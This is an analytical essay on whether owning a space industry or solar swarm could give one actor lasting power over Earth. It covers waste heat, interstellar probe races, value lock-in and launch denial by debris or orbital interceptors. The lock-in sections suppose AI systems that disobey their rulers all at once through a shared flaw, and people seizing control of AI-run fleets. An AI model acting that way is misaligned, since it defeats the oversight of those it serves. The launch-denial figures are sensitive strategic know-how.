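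Balbi and Lingam draw on earlier research to treat the last three levels of warming as danger points. A rapid rise of 6 °C might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and 12 °C could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for humans. At 42 °C, Earth could start to lose its oceans. The formula also ignores how the climate responds to warming. Climate scientists expect doubled carbon dioxide to cause about 3 °C of warming once water vapour, clouds and ice have adjusted, so a hundredfold import would probably warm Earth by closer to 3 °C than 1.2 °C.

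The limit can be raised. Imports that replaced fossil fuels would add no heat and would cut carbon emissions. Anyone able to build the collectors could also build a shade in space. Blocking 1.6% of Earth's sunlight would offset a hundredfold import, and a thousandfold import would require blocking about 16%. Even if the shade blocked all sunlight, Earth could take in only about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts without warming, which is one part in 3 million of what the swarm produces. The shade would give its owner more leverage over Earth than selling power would, because the planet would overheat if the owner removed it.

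Selling power doesn't require a swarm near the Sun either. If collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun delivered a sixth of the sunlight that fell on them, about 9 million square kilometres of them, slightly less than the area of China, would supply the whole hundredfold import. A seller would want them close to Earth because a microwave beam spreads as it travels. To aim at a receiver 10 kilometres wide, a transmitter in geostationary orbit (36,000 kilometres up) would have to be about 430 metres across. One at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to be about 1,100 kilometres across, even at its nearest to Earth. A rival that had lost the contest for the Sun could therefore still sell power from near Earth.

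Customers could also generate more of their own energy on Earth. In sunny places, solar panels that are 20% efficient could supply ten times the world's present energy use from about 3% of its land. Supplying a hundred times present use would take more than a quarter of the land. This alternative would limit the price a seller in space could charge, at least until people ran short of land.

Customers might not want that much energy for a long time. UC San Diego's *Outer limits diminishing resources* describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumes that energy use keeps growing tenfold each century, as it has in the past. At that rate, a hundredfold rise would take 200 years. If energy use instead doubled every year, it would take less than seven years.

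Hein and Rudelle (2020) also conclude that waste heat limits the size of Earth's economy. But they extrapolate the past relationship between GDP and energy use, which might not hold if people on Earth could buy things whose production released its waste heat in space.

### Selling computing

A computer near the Sun releases its heat there and sends only results to Earth. If Earth spent its entire 2 × 10¹⁵ watts on computing, a swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light could still do 190 million times as much with equally efficient chips. Computing is therefore the one product the swarm's owner could sell to Earth in enormous quantities without heating the planet.

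Some people expect computing in orbit to become a business long before anyone builds a swarm. Leicht, in *Escape velocity*, thinks much of the computing capacity added in the 2030s could be in orbit, because developers are running out of sites on Earth where they can quickly connect to cheap power. Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram. A commenter on Forethought's report replied that Earth still has plenty of places where few people would object to a data centre, or where regulators care more about the money than about local opposition. The commenter's point matters while companies have to launch their hardware from Earth. A self-replicating industry in space that made its own chips would have no launch costs, and data centres on Earth might be unable to match its prices.

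Distance makes some kinds of computing impractical. A signal takes 5 to 12 minutes to travel between Earth and a collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun, so a computer there couldn't steer a robot on Earth or hold a conversation with someone on Earth. Chips scattered around the Sun would also be slow at work that requires them to constantly exchange results. They would do better at large problems that split into independent parts, such as testing millions of designs for a drug.

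A seller of computing could still choose what to withhold. One commenter on Forethought's essay about outgrowing the world expects a company with superintelligent AI to keep its best AI and machines for itself, sell the second best, and refuse any sale that might help a buyer settle space. Davidson pointed out that people with money could buy AI and advanced machines and use them to expand into space themselves. That works if several sellers compete, but if only one has anything close to the best technology, it decides what its customers can buy.

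A government that refused to buy computing from a monopoly seller would keep what it already had, so the seller could hold back Earth's progress without controlling its governments. The seller would probably gain more by using its computing to improve its own AI and weapons than by selling it.

### Outproducing Earth

Factories in space could also make goods for Earth. Most of the heat from making them would stay in space, but bringing them down would release heat on Earth. Anything that falls to Earth from far away releases at least 63 megajoules per kilogram, although some of that heat would escape from the upper atmosphere. Making a kilogram of steel takes about 13 megajoules, so importing steel from space would release almost five times as much heat as making it here. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes about 76 megajoules, so importing it would release about as much heat as making it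 here. Computer chips take far more energy per kilogram to make, so importing them would release much less heat.

The heat released by goods falling to Earth wouldn't prevent imports on a huge scale. If this were the only source of added heat, a limit of 2 × 10¹⁵ watts would allow about a trillion tonnes a year, or 125 tonnes for each person alive today. The owner of a swarm could sell nearly every manufactured product more cheaply than firms on Earth could. This would give the owner power only if governments let their own industries close.

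Suppose they didn't, and Earth's economy grew to 100 times its present energy use and stopped there. Eight billion people would each have 250 kilowatts, about 25 times what an average American uses now. The economy in space might be 190 million times larger, but if Earth were self-sufficient, its farms, hospitals and factories would produce as much as they would have without it. Its people would lose their say over the rest of the solar system's resources, and would have to buy or ask for any share they wanted.

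A country that bought cheap chips and medicines from space would gain from the trade every year until the seller threatened to stop selling. Staying self-sufficient would mean paying to keep its own factories open, much as governments now pay to protect farming and chip-making. Small countries couldn't make everything and would have to rely on one another, so the seller could try to win them over one at a time with good terms.

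Trade has led to political rule before. *Outsourcing the final frontier* compares SpaceX with the European East India Companies, whose history shows how firms on a distant frontier can gain market power, exploit unclear laws and blur the line between public and private authority. The English company ended up governing much of India. Trade gave it the money and local contacts it needed for conquest, but it also had an army, which won decisive battles in Bengal in 1757 and 1764, and it relied on Indian soldiers, bankers and allied rulers. The owner of a swarm might have plenty of money but no army or allies on Earth.

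Present-day examples also suggest that economic size alone doesn't give control, as Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in reply to Forethought. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country, largely because both have nuclear weapons. Nobody has ever had an economy 190 million times larger than a rival's, though, and a lead that large would probably bring a lead in weapons too.

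### Using force from space

In a short essay, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, Barten considers a world with several superintelligent AI systems, some of which defend Earth on behalf of companies, armies or governments. These institutions might never expand beyond Earth, because they didn't want to or because it was outside their mandate. A hostile system could then take the resources in space and build weapons that nobody on Earth could defend against or recover from.

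Barten generalizes from this example that if gathering resources can lead to a decisive strategic advantage, the defenders must gather enough of them to defeat any weapon that an attacker could build from the rest. This rule does not settle whether resources in space can lead to such an advantage over Earth, because it assumes that they can.

One reader thought Earth would have the advantage at first. Structures in space are thin and wide, and even small debris can damage them, so a defender on Earth could wreck a huge one for much less than it cost to build. The reader expected this advantage to last until the energy gap became very large, since a swarm could eventually produce many orders of magnitude more energy than Earth. Barten tended to agree but replied that an attacker could gather its resources farther from Earth.

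A small object would be a greater threat to a single large structure that has to keep an exact shape than to a swarm of separate collectors, where a hit on one would leave the others working. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, recommends a similar approach for satellites, spreading many small ones over several orbits so that services survive an attack. Destroying a swarm would probably mean hitting most of its collectors or starting a chain of collisions among them. An attacker would gain more by targeting the factories that make the collectors or the computers that steer them.

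A growing industry can also replace what it loses. If an attack destroys a fraction f of it and the rest keeps doubling, the industry returns to its earlier size after log₂(1/(1 − f)) doublings.

| Share destroyed | Doublings lost | Delay if industry doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 year | 1 month |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
| 99% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |
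| 99.9% | 10 | 10 years | 10 months |

To stop the growth, a defender would have to destroy half of the industry in every doubling time or wipe it out completely. Wiping it out is realistic only while the industry is small and in one place.

Physical conditions favour Earth in some ways and space in others. Collectors have to sit in open sunlight, whereas people on Earth can put factories and command posts under rock. But anything launched from Earth needs at least 63 megajoules per kilogram to escape the planet's gravity, and anything arriving from space gains that much energy as it falls. The lowest-energy path between Earth and Mercury's orbit takes about three and a half months, so an industry that doubled every month would grow 11-fold while an attack was on its way.

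### When the balance might turn

A 100-tonne seed needs about 30 doublings to match an Earth economy using 2 × 10¹⁵ watts. Until then, Earth has more energy, and its task is easier because breaking things takes less effort than building them.

After that, the outcome depends on how much less energy it takes to destroy a structure than to replace it. Suppose Earth needs a thousandth as much energy to destroy a structure as the owner needs to replace it. Earth then stays ahead until the owner has 1,000 times as much energy as Earth, which takes ten more doublings. Even a million-to-one advantage would last only 20 doublings, or 20 years if industry doubles every year and 20 months if it doubles every month. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would have 190 million times as much energy as Earth, about 27 doublings after the two sides were level.

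Nobody knows the cost ratio, and it might change as both sides improve their technology. The calculation also assumes that Earth stays at its heat limit and builds nothing in space. But a fixed advantage in destruction delays the shift in power by only a fixed number of doublings, and waste heat prevents industry on Earth from growing to match the swarm. The defenders would have to act while the swarm's industry was small or build a large industry in space themselves, in which case the contest would be between two powers in space.

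By the time a swarm caught a thousandth of the Sun's light, its owner could threaten Earth's climate. If the owner could deliver about one part in 4 million of the swarm's output to Earth, the planet would warm by 42 °C. Governments that believed the threat would have strong reasons to give in.

Even so, the ability to ruin Earth would not be enough to govern it. To make officials, soldiers and taxpayers obey, the owner would need to know what they were doing and be able to punish some of them without harming everyone. That would require police or robots on the ground, or local governments willing to enforce its orders. A threat to heat the whole planet would also be hard to believe while the owner's family, voters or staff lived there. One commenter on Forethought's essay thinks this would change within about 50 years of an intelligence explosion, because so many of the leading country's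 people and factories would be in space that even a nuclear attack on it would hardly matter.

The owner's motives would change too. In the early years, it might want Earth's chips, rockets and skilled workers, but it would be too weak to take them by force. Later it could probably take them but would no longer need them. Its remaining reason to coerce Earth would be fear that someone there might attack it or build a competing swarm. It could deal with that threat by controlling only launches and weapons, which would fall short of complete world domination.

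### Distance and imported parts

An owner on Earth might have trouble keeping control of the swarm. A round-trip signal to a collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun takes 10 to 23 minutes, so the machines would have to make most decisions themselves. In a crisis, the owner would depend on AI systems continuing to follow orders. The people who maintained those systems or held the command codes could try to take over.

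If a company owned the swarm, its managers, offices and ground stations would probably be on Earth, where a government could seize them. Something similar happened to the English East India Company. Letters between London and India took months, and the company's officers in India fought wars that its directors in London hadn't ordered. The British government gradually tightened its control over the company and took over its rule in India in 1858. But a foreign government couldn't take over a powerful state's swarm without confronting that state.

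Reliance on parts from Earth would weaken the owner's position most while the industry was growing. An industry of 105 million tonnes that made 96% of its own mass, with equipment lasting seven years on average, would have to import about 600,000 tonnes a year just to stay the same size. At four kilograms launched for each one landed, that is 24,000 flights a year of a rocket carrying 100 tonnes to orbit. If a government cut off this traffic and the industry could make no replacements, half of the equipment would wear out in about five years.

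The owner could prepare for an embargo by storing imported parts in advance. If the industry made 96% of its own mass, the owner couldn't store enough parts to keep it doubling for long. But if it imported only bare chips, 42 flights could deliver enough chips for its first 20 doublings before anyone had reason to impose an embargo.

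## Would the advantage last?

Davidson's Forethought essay gives the main argument that an owner whose industry no longer needed parts from Earth could keep what it had won. Rivals can copy a technology, but they can't use sunlight that someone else's collectors have already caught, so a country that took 90% of the sunlight during a temporary lead would keep that share after the lead ended. Davidson adds that a country holding more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources could plausibly ensure that it eventually controlled everything beyond the solar system.

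If this argument is right, each side would keep its share permanently, but the leader would not necessarily rule the follower. A follower with a tenth of the Sun's light would have about 2 trillion times the energy people use today. Because sunlight has to be collected continuously, the leader would also have to keep replacing worn-out collectors and defending its place around the Sun against a rival that by then has equally good technology.

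### Launches to other galaxies

Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, as *How to make the future better* points out, so a permanent lead would have to extend there. Armstrong and Sandberg designed their Mercury swarm to power this kind of expansion. Fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, would fire probes straight at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a rocket to slow down on arrival and a replicator, a small machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds an industry from local material.

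The mass of the replicator matters most. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed 30 grams, partly by analogy with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by Freitas for a probe that would take 500 years to copy itself. The table shows how long the launchers would need the swarm's entire output, after losses.

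| Rocket used to slow down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

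The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion row, which has the slowest probes of the four. Fusion probes can reach fewer than a fifth of the galaxies that the faster probes could. In the last row, the probes rely on the expansion of the universe to slow down, which works only for very distant galaxies.

The energy needed for launch grows in proportion to the replicator's mass. With a 100-tonne seed like the one in NASA's lunar study, a launch using fusion rockets would take about 2,300 years of the swarm's output. Launching in an afternoon therefore depends on shrinking a self-copying factory to the weight of a few coins.

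Dust is the other weak point. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about 31 probes would have to be launched for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and rounded this up to 40. The number rises exponentially with the density of dust, so if there were ten times as many dangerous grains, the 31 would become about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledged that it would then be hard to get beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours.

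If launching takes as little energy as Armstrong and Sandberg think, the losers could do it too. A rival with a thousandth of the Sun's output could power the six-hour launch in 250 days. An actor with the other 99.9% would have to stop that launch or reach the galaxies first. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the same problem within a single civilisation, where a criminal or persecuted group might leave so fast that, because the universe is expanding, nobody could ever catch it. They thought the best way for a dominant group to prevent this would be to send "police probes" to most of the universe before anyone else left.

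### Why the first to leave may not arrive first

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan gives early launchers an advantage, because distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. But a faster probe can overtake a slower one. A rival that launches d years later, at speed v₂ instead of v₁, still arrives first over a distance L if

d < L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

The speeds are fractions of the speed of light and L is in light-years. The table applies the formula to four journeys, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

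| Destination | Distance (light-years) | Delay a probe at 99% can afford against one at 80% | Delay a probe at 99.9% can afford against one at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 | 1 year | 2 weeks |
| Far side of the galaxy | 100,000 | 24,000 years | 900 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 600,000 years | 23,000 years |
| A distant galaxy | 1 billion | 240 million years | 9 million years |

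A head start of a few years could decide who gets the nearest stars, but it hardly matters over longer distances unless the first probes travel at the highest speed anyone will ever reach. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) concludes that rational groups might therefore wait to launch until their technology can't improve any further. At that point, the group with the most resources wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places at higher speeds.

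He shows this for a civilisation that can convert mass perfectly into energy, something no known technology comes close to doing. If a group makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest as launch energy, the probes reach a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Suppose one group has 10% of the available mass and turns half of it into probes, which travel at 87% of light speed. The group with the other 90% can launch an equal mass of probes using only a eighteenth of its own, and they travel at 99.8%. On a journey of 100,000 light-years, they arrive about 15,000 years earlier.

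The weaker group could concentrate its resources on a few targets, sending a ninth as many probes as the stronger group, at the same speed. If the stronger group found out, it could speed up its own probes to those targets, so the weaker group's chance depends on secrecy. Its chance also improves if dust limits how fast probes can travel, since extra energy beyond that point wouldn't help either side.

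Taking nearby stars first can also beat a direct launch. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches directly at a star 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years. The same launch would take its weaker rival 361 years. But if the rival first spends between 7 and 40 years collecting resources from nearby stars, it can arrive before the leader, in as little as 214 years. Sandberg calls the leader's choice a major strategic mistake, since the leader could have taken the nearby stars itself.

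These results support Davidson's suggestion that whoever holds most of the solar system could go on to hold the rest. But they assume that the leader can see its rivals' launches and uses a good strategy in the race.

### Can one star system conquer another?

Stone doubts that one actor could dominate the galaxy, especially if several already have swarms around the Sun. He guesses that a star system with a swarm could defend itself with about a fifth of the resources the attacker uses, and perhaps as little as a twentieth.

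Most of his reasons involve distance. A defender can surround its system with a cloud of debris that absorbs the first shots and gives warning of the rest. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, fires without knowing what defences will be there when its weapons arrive, and waits another century to learn whether they worked. By then the defender may have rebuilt. Even after a successful strike, the attacker would still have to send enough ships to occupy the system. Sandberg adds that a defender could destroy its own resources to keep an invader from getting them. The invader would then use more resources than it gained, though this wouldn't deter one that wanted only to destroy.

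A five-to-one advantage for defenders protects star systems of equal strength from each other, but an empire could still overwhelm a single system. A hundred systems that each spent 5% of their energy on the same target would match the entire output of five systems, which Stone guesses is enough to break through. But they would have to agree on the attack, and a message and its reply take 200 years between systems 100 light-years apart.

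Strong defences also make it harder to dislodge whoever settles a star first, so one actor is less likely to conquer everybody else's stars and the original division is more likely to last. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that the first allocation of star systems would strongly shape the final one, even if the owners traded afterwards. Stone thinks a new settlement would be vulnerable for about its first 20 years, before it had built a simple swarm. If he is right, someone who reached most stars more than 20 years ahead of everyone else could keep them, and an actor that controlled the Sun would be best placed to get that lead.

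### Hanson's race for the stars

If several actors leave the solar system, competition might change what they become. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of settlers moving from star to star when nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so each one belongs to whoever lands first. A colony grows, then launches "seeds", most of which die on the way. The average number of new colonies it founds is

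G = R/(C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony can put into seeds, C is the amount each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that must leave for one to survive the journey.

If a colony can build a million seeds and one in a thousand survives, it founds a thousand colonies. A colony that sends its seeds faster, or launches earlier when it can build fewer, might found only ten, but they will be further ahead. Its descendants reach the empty stars first, and the slower colonies find those stars occupied. As long as colonies leave more than one successor on average, some colony can give up a little growth for a little more speed. After enough generations, each colony at the front of the wave therefore uses all its growth for launches and leaves one successor on average. Hanson also expects the regions behind the front to contain large amounts of resources that nobody stayed to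 use.

This result depends on selection acting over many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that probes sent directly to their targets would reach every colony in at most two steps from the original civilisation, leaving little time for the most reckless settlers to take over. Sandberg later calculated that the resources spent on speed would be very small compared with the space they opened up. The exception is that rivals already at the speed limit might keep launching extra probes for more chances to win, which could use up any amount of material.

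A 2012 post on Reflective Disequilibrium, written in response to Hanson, describes two hypothetical neighbouring civilisations. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the "Locusts" want only to expand. The Locusts' gain depends mainly on how many resources the Eudaimonians use to support happy lives before the race to expand is over. If the Eudaimonians are patient, they can expand first and create those lives afterwards, losing little territory to the Locusts.

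A lone winner would have to race only the expansion of the universe and possibly aliens, so it could send fewer probes and save resources for later. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early, instead of in the very distant future, could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. But if the winner's own settlers became independent, they could race each other just as rivals would. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls the likely size of the waste "pretty unclear", because nobody knows how quickly settlers could turn most of a star's energy into faster probes.

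An actor who avoided wasting resources could still use them badly. Stone is about 90% confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe, but he also expects that an actor who seized control would probably do something awful with it.

### How a winner could lose control from within

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022) lists what has made regimes unstable in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, changes that favour new values, and revolt. A ruler who controlled the whole solar system would have no foreign enemies unless aliens existed. The report argues that AGI could deal with the other causes, because it would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and build institutions around it.

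Copying digital information is the easiest part. Suppose an AI system and its instructions take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the owner keeps 11 copies in different places. Once a year, machines compare the copies and correct each bit by majority vote. Suppose also that each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing during the year, independently of the others. An error would survive only if at least six copies of the same bit changed in the same year. The chance of any such error in a billion years is about four in a trillion.

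This protects against accidents but not against someone who deliberately changes all the copies. It also doesn't guarantee that the AI will apply its instructions as the ruler would have wanted in situations nobody foresaw. An AI that learns from experience changes, and present systems don't store their goals in a separate file that could be locked while the rest keeps learning. The owner could restore the original from time to time, but the AI would then lose what it had learned about its surroundings.

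Succession would be easier to avoid if rulers didn't die. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists the first immortal beings and AGI-enforced institutions among the developments that could have extremely lasting effects. A ruler who lived for thousands of years could still change their mind, and a ruling group could still split. Handing power to an AI with fixed goals would remove both risks, but the rulers could no longer correct a mistake in those goals.

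Rulers have also depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. A coup run with obedient AI systems, as in Davidson's scenario, would remove most of that check. The ruler would then depend on the AI systems, and if they were all copies of one system, a flaw that made one disobey could make them all disobey at once. Using several designs would reduce that danger but increase the chance that at least one was disloyal from the start.

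No AI can make signals travel faster than light. Forethought points out that nearby galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a conquest and prepare a response, so punishment from a distance can't keep order. An owner would have to rely on agents that were already there, such as guardian AIs on every probe. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a single decision-maker could set the probes' programming at the start and that it could stay unchangeable. Instead of communicating, the owner would then rely on copies that made the decisions the owner would have made.

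With so many copies, even rare failures add up. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so if each had a settled system with a one-in-a-billion chance of ever breaking away, about 250 would break away. For a 90% chance that none did, the risk for each would have to be below one in 2 trillion. But a few rebel systems needn't end the owner's rule, because their neighbours would already be occupied and, if Stone is right about defence, hard to conquer. Forethought worries more about a rebel that found a way to destroy everything around it, which might not be physically possible.

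Holden Karnofsky's view that settlement could fix values for billions of years appears in the 80,000 Hours guide, but in a post on his blog Cold Takes, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. *AGI and Lock-in*, published the following year, supplies much of the missing detail but argues only that such stability would be technologically feasible. Whether anyone who won control of the Sun would choose such stability, and get the design right at the first attempt, depends on people and institutions as much as on machines.

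## Can access to space be controlled from Earth's surface?

An actor that controlled the Sun's output might be very hard to remove, so the best time to prevent or secure that control is before the industry leaves Earth. The first machines have to go up on rockets, which are easy to watch and to stop. Heavy rockets launch from a few fixed sites. China's Long March 5, for example, launches only from Wenchang, on Hainan. Infrared satellites can see a rocket once it rises above the clouds, usually within a minute of take-off. The industry would also need chips and other parts from Earth for some time.

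A monopolist could use control over launches to keep its rivals on the ground while its own industry grew, but a group of governments could use the same control to stop anyone from starting such an industry alone.

### Who launches now

SpaceX puts most of the world's cargo into orbit. In the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing, the company claimed more than 80% of the mass launched worldwide in every year since 2023, about 7,400 tonnes in all, or roughly 2,300 tonnes a year (Fortune, 2026). Most of it was SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, so the share reflects the company's demand as well as its capacity. SpaceX also made 94% of American launches in 2025, according to a Bennett School (2026) article on the work of the economist Alessio Terzi.

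Parrack and Davidson claim on the Forethought podcast that Starship could give the United States around 99% of world launch capacity. This assumes that Starship flies very often and that nobody else soon has a similar rocket. If SpaceX launches 80% of the total mass, everyone else together launches about 570 tonnes a year. The table shows SpaceX's share if it keeps up its present launches and adds Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each.

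| Starship flights a year | SpaceX's share if others launch as much as now | SpaceX's share if a rival also flies a 100-tonne rocket 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 54% |
| 300 | 98% | 75% |
| 540 | 99% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 91% |

Reaching a 99% share would take about 540 Starship flights a year, more than three times as many as SpaceX launched in 2025 with much smaller rockets. The share would also fall quickly once a rival had a comparable rocket. Starburst's *Launch after launch* reports that China's planned Long March 9 is supposed to carry more than 100 tonnes. Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026) reports that SpaceX spent $3 billion developing Starship in 2025. A large government could easily afford that, so the American lead depends more on how long rivals take to build such a rocket than on its cost.

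A dominant launch company can hold back some competitors without using force. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026), a Foreign Policy Research Institute study of missile defence, cites a report that a Falcon 9 launch costs SpaceX as little as $15 million. SpaceX raised its price to customers to $74 million in early 2026. It could charge an asteroid-mining start-up even more, or refuse to launch the start-up's machines. But China has its own rockets. To keep China out of space, the leader would have to physically stop its launches, perhaps by filling low orbits with debris or shooting the rockets down.

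### Could debris close off space?

Fin Moorhouse studied the first of these methods in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). He presents it as a rough research note and isn't very confident in its methods. He estimates how many dangerous fragments a rocket would hit on its way through low orbit:

E = nσvT

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, and σ is the area the rocket presents to them, which he puts at 100 square metres. The fragments' speed relative to the rocket, v, is about 10 kilometres per second. The time the rocket takes to climb from 250 to 1,250 kilometres, T, is about 500 seconds. If a single hit is enough to destroy the rocket, its chance of surviving the climb is e^(−E).

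Moorhouse estimates E at about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one lost rocket in 2 million launches, based on the rate at which debris now disables satellites. The risk is so low because a rocket crosses the debris in minutes, whereas satellites stay in it for years.

Debris could build up by accident. In a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome, collisions create fragments that cause more collisions. Moorhouse's simplest model of this is

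dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

The number of objects in low orbit grows without limit if operators add more than λ²/(4β) each year, where λ is the fraction that leave orbit each year and β sets how often objects collide. With β at one in a million and λ at 5%, that threshold is 625 new objects a year, and operators launched about 3,000 in 2024. If λ were 12%, the threshold would be 3,600, and at the 2024 launch rate the total would settle at around 35,000. Faster disposal of old satellites could therefore prevent runaway growth. Moorhouse thinks runaway growth is more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep breaking the disposal rules and nobody gets much better at avoiding or removing debris.

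Even a severe accident probably wouldn't stop rockets from leaving Earth. But an actor that wanted to stop them could release huge numbers of grains about a millimetre across.

| Debris in low orbit | Expected fatal hits per launch (E) | Chance that a launch gets through | Launches needed for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0000005 | almost 100% | 1 |
| After an accidental chain reaction (pessimistic) | 0.005 | 99.5% | 1 |
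| The same with 50 times the mass | 0.25 | 78% | 1 |
| 12,000 tonnes of millimetre grains | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 15,000 |
| 120,000 tonnes of millimetre grains | 100 | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10⁴³ |

The tonnages in the last two rows are double Moorhouse's because he makes two errors that partly cancel. He converts kilograms to tonnes incorrectly, which makes the amounts ten times too small. He also uses the 1,000 kilometres that the rocket climbs, when his formula needs the 5,000 kilometres that fragments travel relative to the rocket in that time, which makes the amounts five times too large.

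At $1,000 per kilogram, launching 12,000 tonnes would cost about $12 billion, which a large government could afford. But the 12,000-tonne estimate assumes that every grain is the ideal size and every hit is fatal. Moorhouse expects the real amount to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger.

Shielding is the main reason he thinks the method would probably fail. At 10 kilometres per second, a one-centimetre piece of aluminium carries about as much energy as 24 grams of TNT. A thin outer sheet, called a Whipple shield, shatters the fragment and spreads its energy over a much wider area of the wall behind. An aluminium wall about 0.7 centimetres thick would stop the fragment if the sheet were 20 centimetres in front of it, and rocket tank walls are already about half a centimetre thick. Without the sheet, the wall would have to be 4.6 centimetres thick. Covering a whole Falcon 9 to that thickness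 would add about 75 tonnes, more than twice the rocket's weight without fuel.

Shielding also becomes more useful as the debris gets worse. A shield that stopped 99% of otherwise fatal hits would reduce the expected number of fatal hits per launch from 100 to 1, letting more than a third of launches through. Getting as many rockets through without the shield would require launching an impossible number. An attacker might find a debris material that passes through the shield's outer sheet without shattering, a possibility Moorhouse acknowledges he knows little about.

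Payload inspection would make the attack harder to start. Launch companies already check what they carry, mostly to protect their rockets, and thousands of tonnes of sand would be very difficult to disguise. Moorhouse suggests international inspections like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear sites. If an attacker tried to launch all the sand quickly, other countries could strike its launch sites or hurry their own spacecraft through before the debris built up. Small grains fall out of orbit within days to months, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them. The attacker would lose its own satellites too, since the debris in the fourth row would hit an unprotected satellite about every two hours.

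An attacker with an industry on the Moon could avoid inspection on Earth. Throwing rock off the Moon takes little energy, but rock thrown towards Earth would swing past and travel back out. Steering it into low orbit would require spacecraft with fuel, or many passes through the upper atmosphere over three to six months, which would give other countries time to respond.

Debris therefore threatens satellites much more than it threatens departing rockets. CSIS's *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?* compares low orbit to the strait, which Iran effectively closed to international shipping with little force. About 30 countries have ballistic missiles, and nearly 80% of working satellites orbit below 800 kilometres, within reach of many of those missiles. The comparison works for satellites, which stay in low orbit, but not for a rocket passing through on its way to the Moon.

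### Shooting rockets down from orbit

Moorhouse left out attacks on launch sites and rockets, but warned that these could be far more effective than debris. Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would create one way to carry them out. Its planners want to put satellites carrying small interceptors in low orbit. The nearest interceptor would fly into a missile while the missile's engines were still burning, before it could release its warheads.

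The same interceptors could hit a rocket carrying a factory to the Moon. Some space rockets are converted missiles, such as Russia's Dnepr, which used the first two stages of the SS-18 nuclear missile and launched from the same silos. Stone and colleagues' 5% estimate for a decisive advantage covers this kind of attack.

Satellites in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, so at any moment most are too far from a given missile to intercept it. An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time from its release until the missile's engines stop. Halving the reach roughly quadruples the number of satellites needed. Lair and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how many interceptors would be needed to have one in range of every missile. The table gives their results for interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres per second and are released 30 seconds after the missile launches.

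| Threat | Missiles launched together | Time before interception is too late | Interceptors needed | Initial cost | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean mobile missiles (hypothetical fast-burning type) | 4 | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| China's densest silo field | 110 | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| Russian silo field with new Sarmat missiles | 34 | 345 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

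The cost estimates are based on $1.3 million per interceptor, which Lair and colleagues put at the extreme low end. The part that hits the target in each of America's existing ground-based interceptors cost about $60 million in today's money. The satellites would last only about five years, so a fifth of them would need replacing every year.

A rocket going to orbit is an easier target than a missile because its engines burn for around eight minutes. By the same method, an interceptor released after 45 seconds could reach a rocket up to 1,800 kilometres away, and about 30 satellites could keep one in range of a single rocket leaving China. Ten rockets launched together would require about 300 satellites. These figures are optimistic because the method assumes that interceptors reach full speed immediately and never miss. But even if the real number were ten times higher, a network far too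 small to stop a nuclear attack could still block a rival's space programme. The rival couldn't easily avoid interception by using faster rockets, since reaching orbital speed in 100 seconds would subject the cargo to an average of about eight times Earth's gravity.

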